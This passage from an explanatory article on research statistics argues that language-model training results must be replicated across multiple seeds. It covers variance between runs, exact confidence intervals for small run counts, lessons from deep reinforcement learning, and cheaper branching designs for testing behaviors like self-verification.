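Here σ_run is the standard deviation of the rate between runs of the same recipe, σ_problem is the standard deviation between problems, and σ_answer is the variation among one model's answers to one problem. Sampling more answers per problem reduces only the last term.

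In an invented example, the average rate is 30 percent, σ_run is 10 percentage points and σ_problem is 25. Each answer either contains a check or doesn't, so the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which leaves about 37 points for σ_answer.

| Design | Answers | Error from runs | Error from problems | Error from answers | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 1,000 problems, 1,000 answers each | 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 10.0 |
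| 3 runs, 1,000 problems, 1 answer each | 3,000 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 10 runs, 1,000 problems, 1 answer each | 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

*Invented example. Errors are in percentage points.*

Ten runs with 10,000 answers give a third of the error of one run with a million. The team with one run also can't detect this problem, because it has only one average and can't tell how much the average varies between runs. It can calculate an error of 0.8 points from its own data, so it might report 30 percent, plus or minus 1.6, when the recipe's true average could easily be 20 or 40. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro collected a million answers, but their data have this limitation because they trained each combination of model and task once.

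σ_run for a behavior can be large even when accuracy is stable. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

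Zheng and colleagues found a milder version of this in reinforcement learning on programming problems. Across three seeds at 32 billion parameters, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points, while the failure rates they list had standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points.

The raw spread between runs can also overstate σ_run. Two models that are equally good overall will succeed on different problems, so their scores on any finite test will differ. The formula above omits this source of variation, which shrinks as researchers add problems. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separated it from real differences between runs by fine-tuning each of two sizes of BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller size, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test problems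 was 0.21. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore made up about 7 percent of the variance in the smaller model and 86 percent in the larger one.

### Exact intervals for a handful of runs

If researchers record only whether a behavior appeared in each run, they can calculate an exact confidence interval for how often the recipe produces it. The usual method, Clopper-Pearson, includes every rate that would give at least a 2.5 percent chance of a count as high as the one observed or higher, and at least a 2.5 percent chance of a count as low or lower.

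For a behavior that appeared in three runs out of three, the lower limit is the rate p at which three successes would have a probability of 2.5 percent:

p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.29

Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with a recipe that fails in 71 percent of runs.

For one run in 18, the count Kou and colleagues reported for "wait" after zero RL, the limits solve

1 − (1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.0014

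(1 − p)¹⁸ + 18p(1 − p)¹⁷ = 0.025, so p = 0.27

The left side of the first equation is the chance of at least one success, and the left side of the second is the chance of at most one. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 27 percent.

| Runs with the behavior | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0 to 84% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 to 91% |
| 3 of 3 | 29 to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48 to 100% |
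| 10 of 10 | 69 to 100% |
| 1 of 18 | 0.1 to 27% |

The row for 0 of 2 applies to the two runs in which Kou and colleagues changed only the training seed. On their own, those two runs would be compatible with a recipe that produces "wait" most of the time. The row for 1 of 3 applies to the fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one of which scored well below the other two. The paper describes this as roughly one run in three scoring low, but three runs are too few to tell whether a low score is rare or usual.

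These intervals assume independent runs of one recipe. The 18 zero-RL runs came from several recipes and only nine base models, so their interval describes that mixture and not any one method. If runs from the same base model always turned out alike, the effective sample size would be nine, and a result of one in nine would give an interval from 0.3 to 48 percent.

A yes-or-no count also doesn't distinguish a run that ends just below the threshold from one that never produced the word, so the rates are usually better evidence when researchers have them.

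### Seeds in earlier reinforcement learning

Researchers who trained agents to play video games or control simulated robots met these problems years before RLVR. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016 for a difference that could only be chance. The team does not explain how it chose this split from the 126 possible ones, so the example shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

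Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how often such errors occur. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs from the 100. With the usual measure, the median score across games, detecting a true 25 percent improvement took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10 percent improvement took about 100. Averaging the middle half of the scores instead required fewer runs.

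Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of single averages, but they found that the bootstrap, a common way of calculating intervals, makes them too narrow when there are few runs. The bootstrap draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed runs, so with three runs it cannot reflect outcomes that none of the three showed. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined this further by running each combination of eight algorithms and 14 simple environments about 334,000 times to approximate the algorithms' true performance. They advise against trusting bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per combination, and estimate that finding the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more.

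These numbers don't transfer directly to language models. The agents mostly started from random weights, whereas runs of zero RL on one base model share everything the model learned in pretraining. Accuracy in Shan's three GRPO runs differed by less than a point. Ranking several similar algorithms is also harder than detecting that a behavior rose from almost no answers to half of them. The rule of counting training runs as the independent observations does transfer, and Mendi and Bent also arrived at it.

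### Whether one run is enough

Many researchers train a model once and evaluate it at length, mainly because of cost. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which studies how training text about a model's intended values affects its later behavior, explains that testing a model across many episodes is cheap compared with retraining it. Most of its results therefore use a single model.

Sampling one model repeatedly is sound for claims about that model. If a company is about to release a model and wants to know whether it checks its work, the company should sample many answers across many problems, prompts and temperatures. A second training run wouldn't help, because it would produce a different model from the one being released. One run can also establish that something is possible. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call such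 results demonstrations and consider them legitimate research as long as nobody presents them as studies of how an algorithm behaves.

The opposing argument depends on what "instills" means. Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to one rat in a maze and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies, which can't be described from watching one rat. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, express the same idea formally. A choice of architecture and training procedure defines a probability distribution over models, and each seed draws one model from it. "This recipe instills self-verification" is then a claim about the distribution, and a single draw doesn't show the distribution's average or spread. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, the measured effect changed sign from one seed to another.

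This argument holds even when a large run is too expensive to repeat. The expense explains why the evidence is missing, and it is a good reason to make a narrower claim. When researchers can't afford to repeat a run, Jordan and colleagues recommend describing the result as one possible outcome. DeepSeek could say without a second run that R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but the claim that reinforcement learning naturally produces reflection requires more runs, because each use of the recipe samples anew from a range of possible outcomes.

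In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) tries to define when one seed is defensible. Verma accepts a single seed if signals within the trial show that variation between seeds must be small. The example is EAGLE-3, which speeds up text generation by having a small model draft tokens that a larger one accepts or rejects. Token acceptance varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 percentage points across temperatures, so Verma puts the uncertainty at about 2 points. Verma does not accept a single seed as evidence for a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning or for any claim that a method is stable across runs.

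Those verdicts are sensible, but the stated principle is too permissive. In the invented example above, the million answers from one run agree closely with each other, yet the runs differ by 10 points, so consistency within a run can't bound the variation between runs. The EAGLE-3 measurement is still safe, because it describes only the finished models and not what training them again would produce.

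The guide also retracts Verma's own earlier claim, based on one seed, that training with heavily compressed weights matched the quality of ordinary training. It calculates that when the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, detecting a 2-point difference at 80 percent power takes about 99 runs per method.

### A cheaper design

Researchers can test reliability with much less compute if they use small models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) trained three base models with two methods, RLVR and supervised fine-tuning, and repeated each combination with five seeds, for 30 runs in total. The team searched for the best settings before starting these runs. Fine-tuning reached higher scores on two of the models, so the team also selected the checkpoint from each fine-tuning run that scored closest to the RLVR run with the same seed. Comparing models at matched scores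 helps researchers avoid mistaking a difference in skill for a difference in behavior. A study of self-verification could do the same, but it would need longer answers, because this team's limit of 256 tokens saves computation but leaves little room for backtracking.

Researchers can save more by starting several branches from a shared checkpoint:

1. Train a few small runs with different seeds and save checkpoints along the way.
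2. From one checkpoint, continue training once with correct rewards and once with random rewards.
3. After a set number of steps, measure the behavior in both branches and take the difference.
4. Repeat this from checkpoints of the other runs.

The two branches share everything that happened before the split, so its effect cancels in the difference between them. If the rate has standard deviation σ in each branch and the two branches of a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). In the earlier calculation, with σ at 10 points, detecting a 10-point difference took about 21 unrelated runs per recipe. With a correlation of 0.8, six or seven pairs would be enough. Researchers would have to measure the correlation, which could be much lower because the branches sample different answers from the first step after the split.

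Sellam and colleagues recommend such pairs for testing changes to a pretrained model. Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples training seeds and test examples separately, so the resulting interval accounts for random variation in both. It still needs a reasonable number of seeds, for the reasons Agarwal and Jordan give.

Even a team that can do only one full training run can learn from short branches off it. Jordan and colleagues suggest freezing the learner, changing one component, training briefly, measuring the effect and then resetting to the frozen state. A laboratory could then test what a reward does to a very large model without retraining it from the start. The results apply only to the checkpoints that this run reached, and short branches can mislead, as the first steps of Shao's code-reasoning curves would have.

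Training runs that branch from a single checkpoint also don't test how much results vary because of training before the split. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated its final fine-tuning and reports the results separately for different intermediate models. Differences among final models trained from the same intermediate model come from the final fine-tuning, while differences between intermediate models can also reflect the earlier training.

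Researchers also have to choose the detector, prompt, temperature, token limit, the training step at which they compare runs, and how large an increase counts in advance. Otherwise they can pick whichever measure favors their conclusion. When Verma compared methods for stabilizing the training of mixture-of-experts models, one method led in validation accuracy at step 40, while another in the same set of runs reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. Measuring reflection involves even more choices, since keyword counts and judge models can give different results on whether it increased.

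The main weakness of small runs is that large models may behave differently. Fehlauer and colleagues compared pretrained models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike across seeds late in training, while those of the smallest never did. Zheng and colleagues likewise found less variation in accuracy at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. In the BERT results, however, the larger model had about ten times the standard deviation of the smaller one. Small runs therefore can't reliably estimate the spread at large scale, and a small model may never develop a behavior that a large one does.

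Small runs can still help in interpreting a single large run. Suppose the rate of checking has a standard deviation of 8 points across ten small runs. A 10-point increase in one large run could easily be chance, but a 50-point increase would be hard to attribute to chance unless the standard deviation were several times larger at that size.
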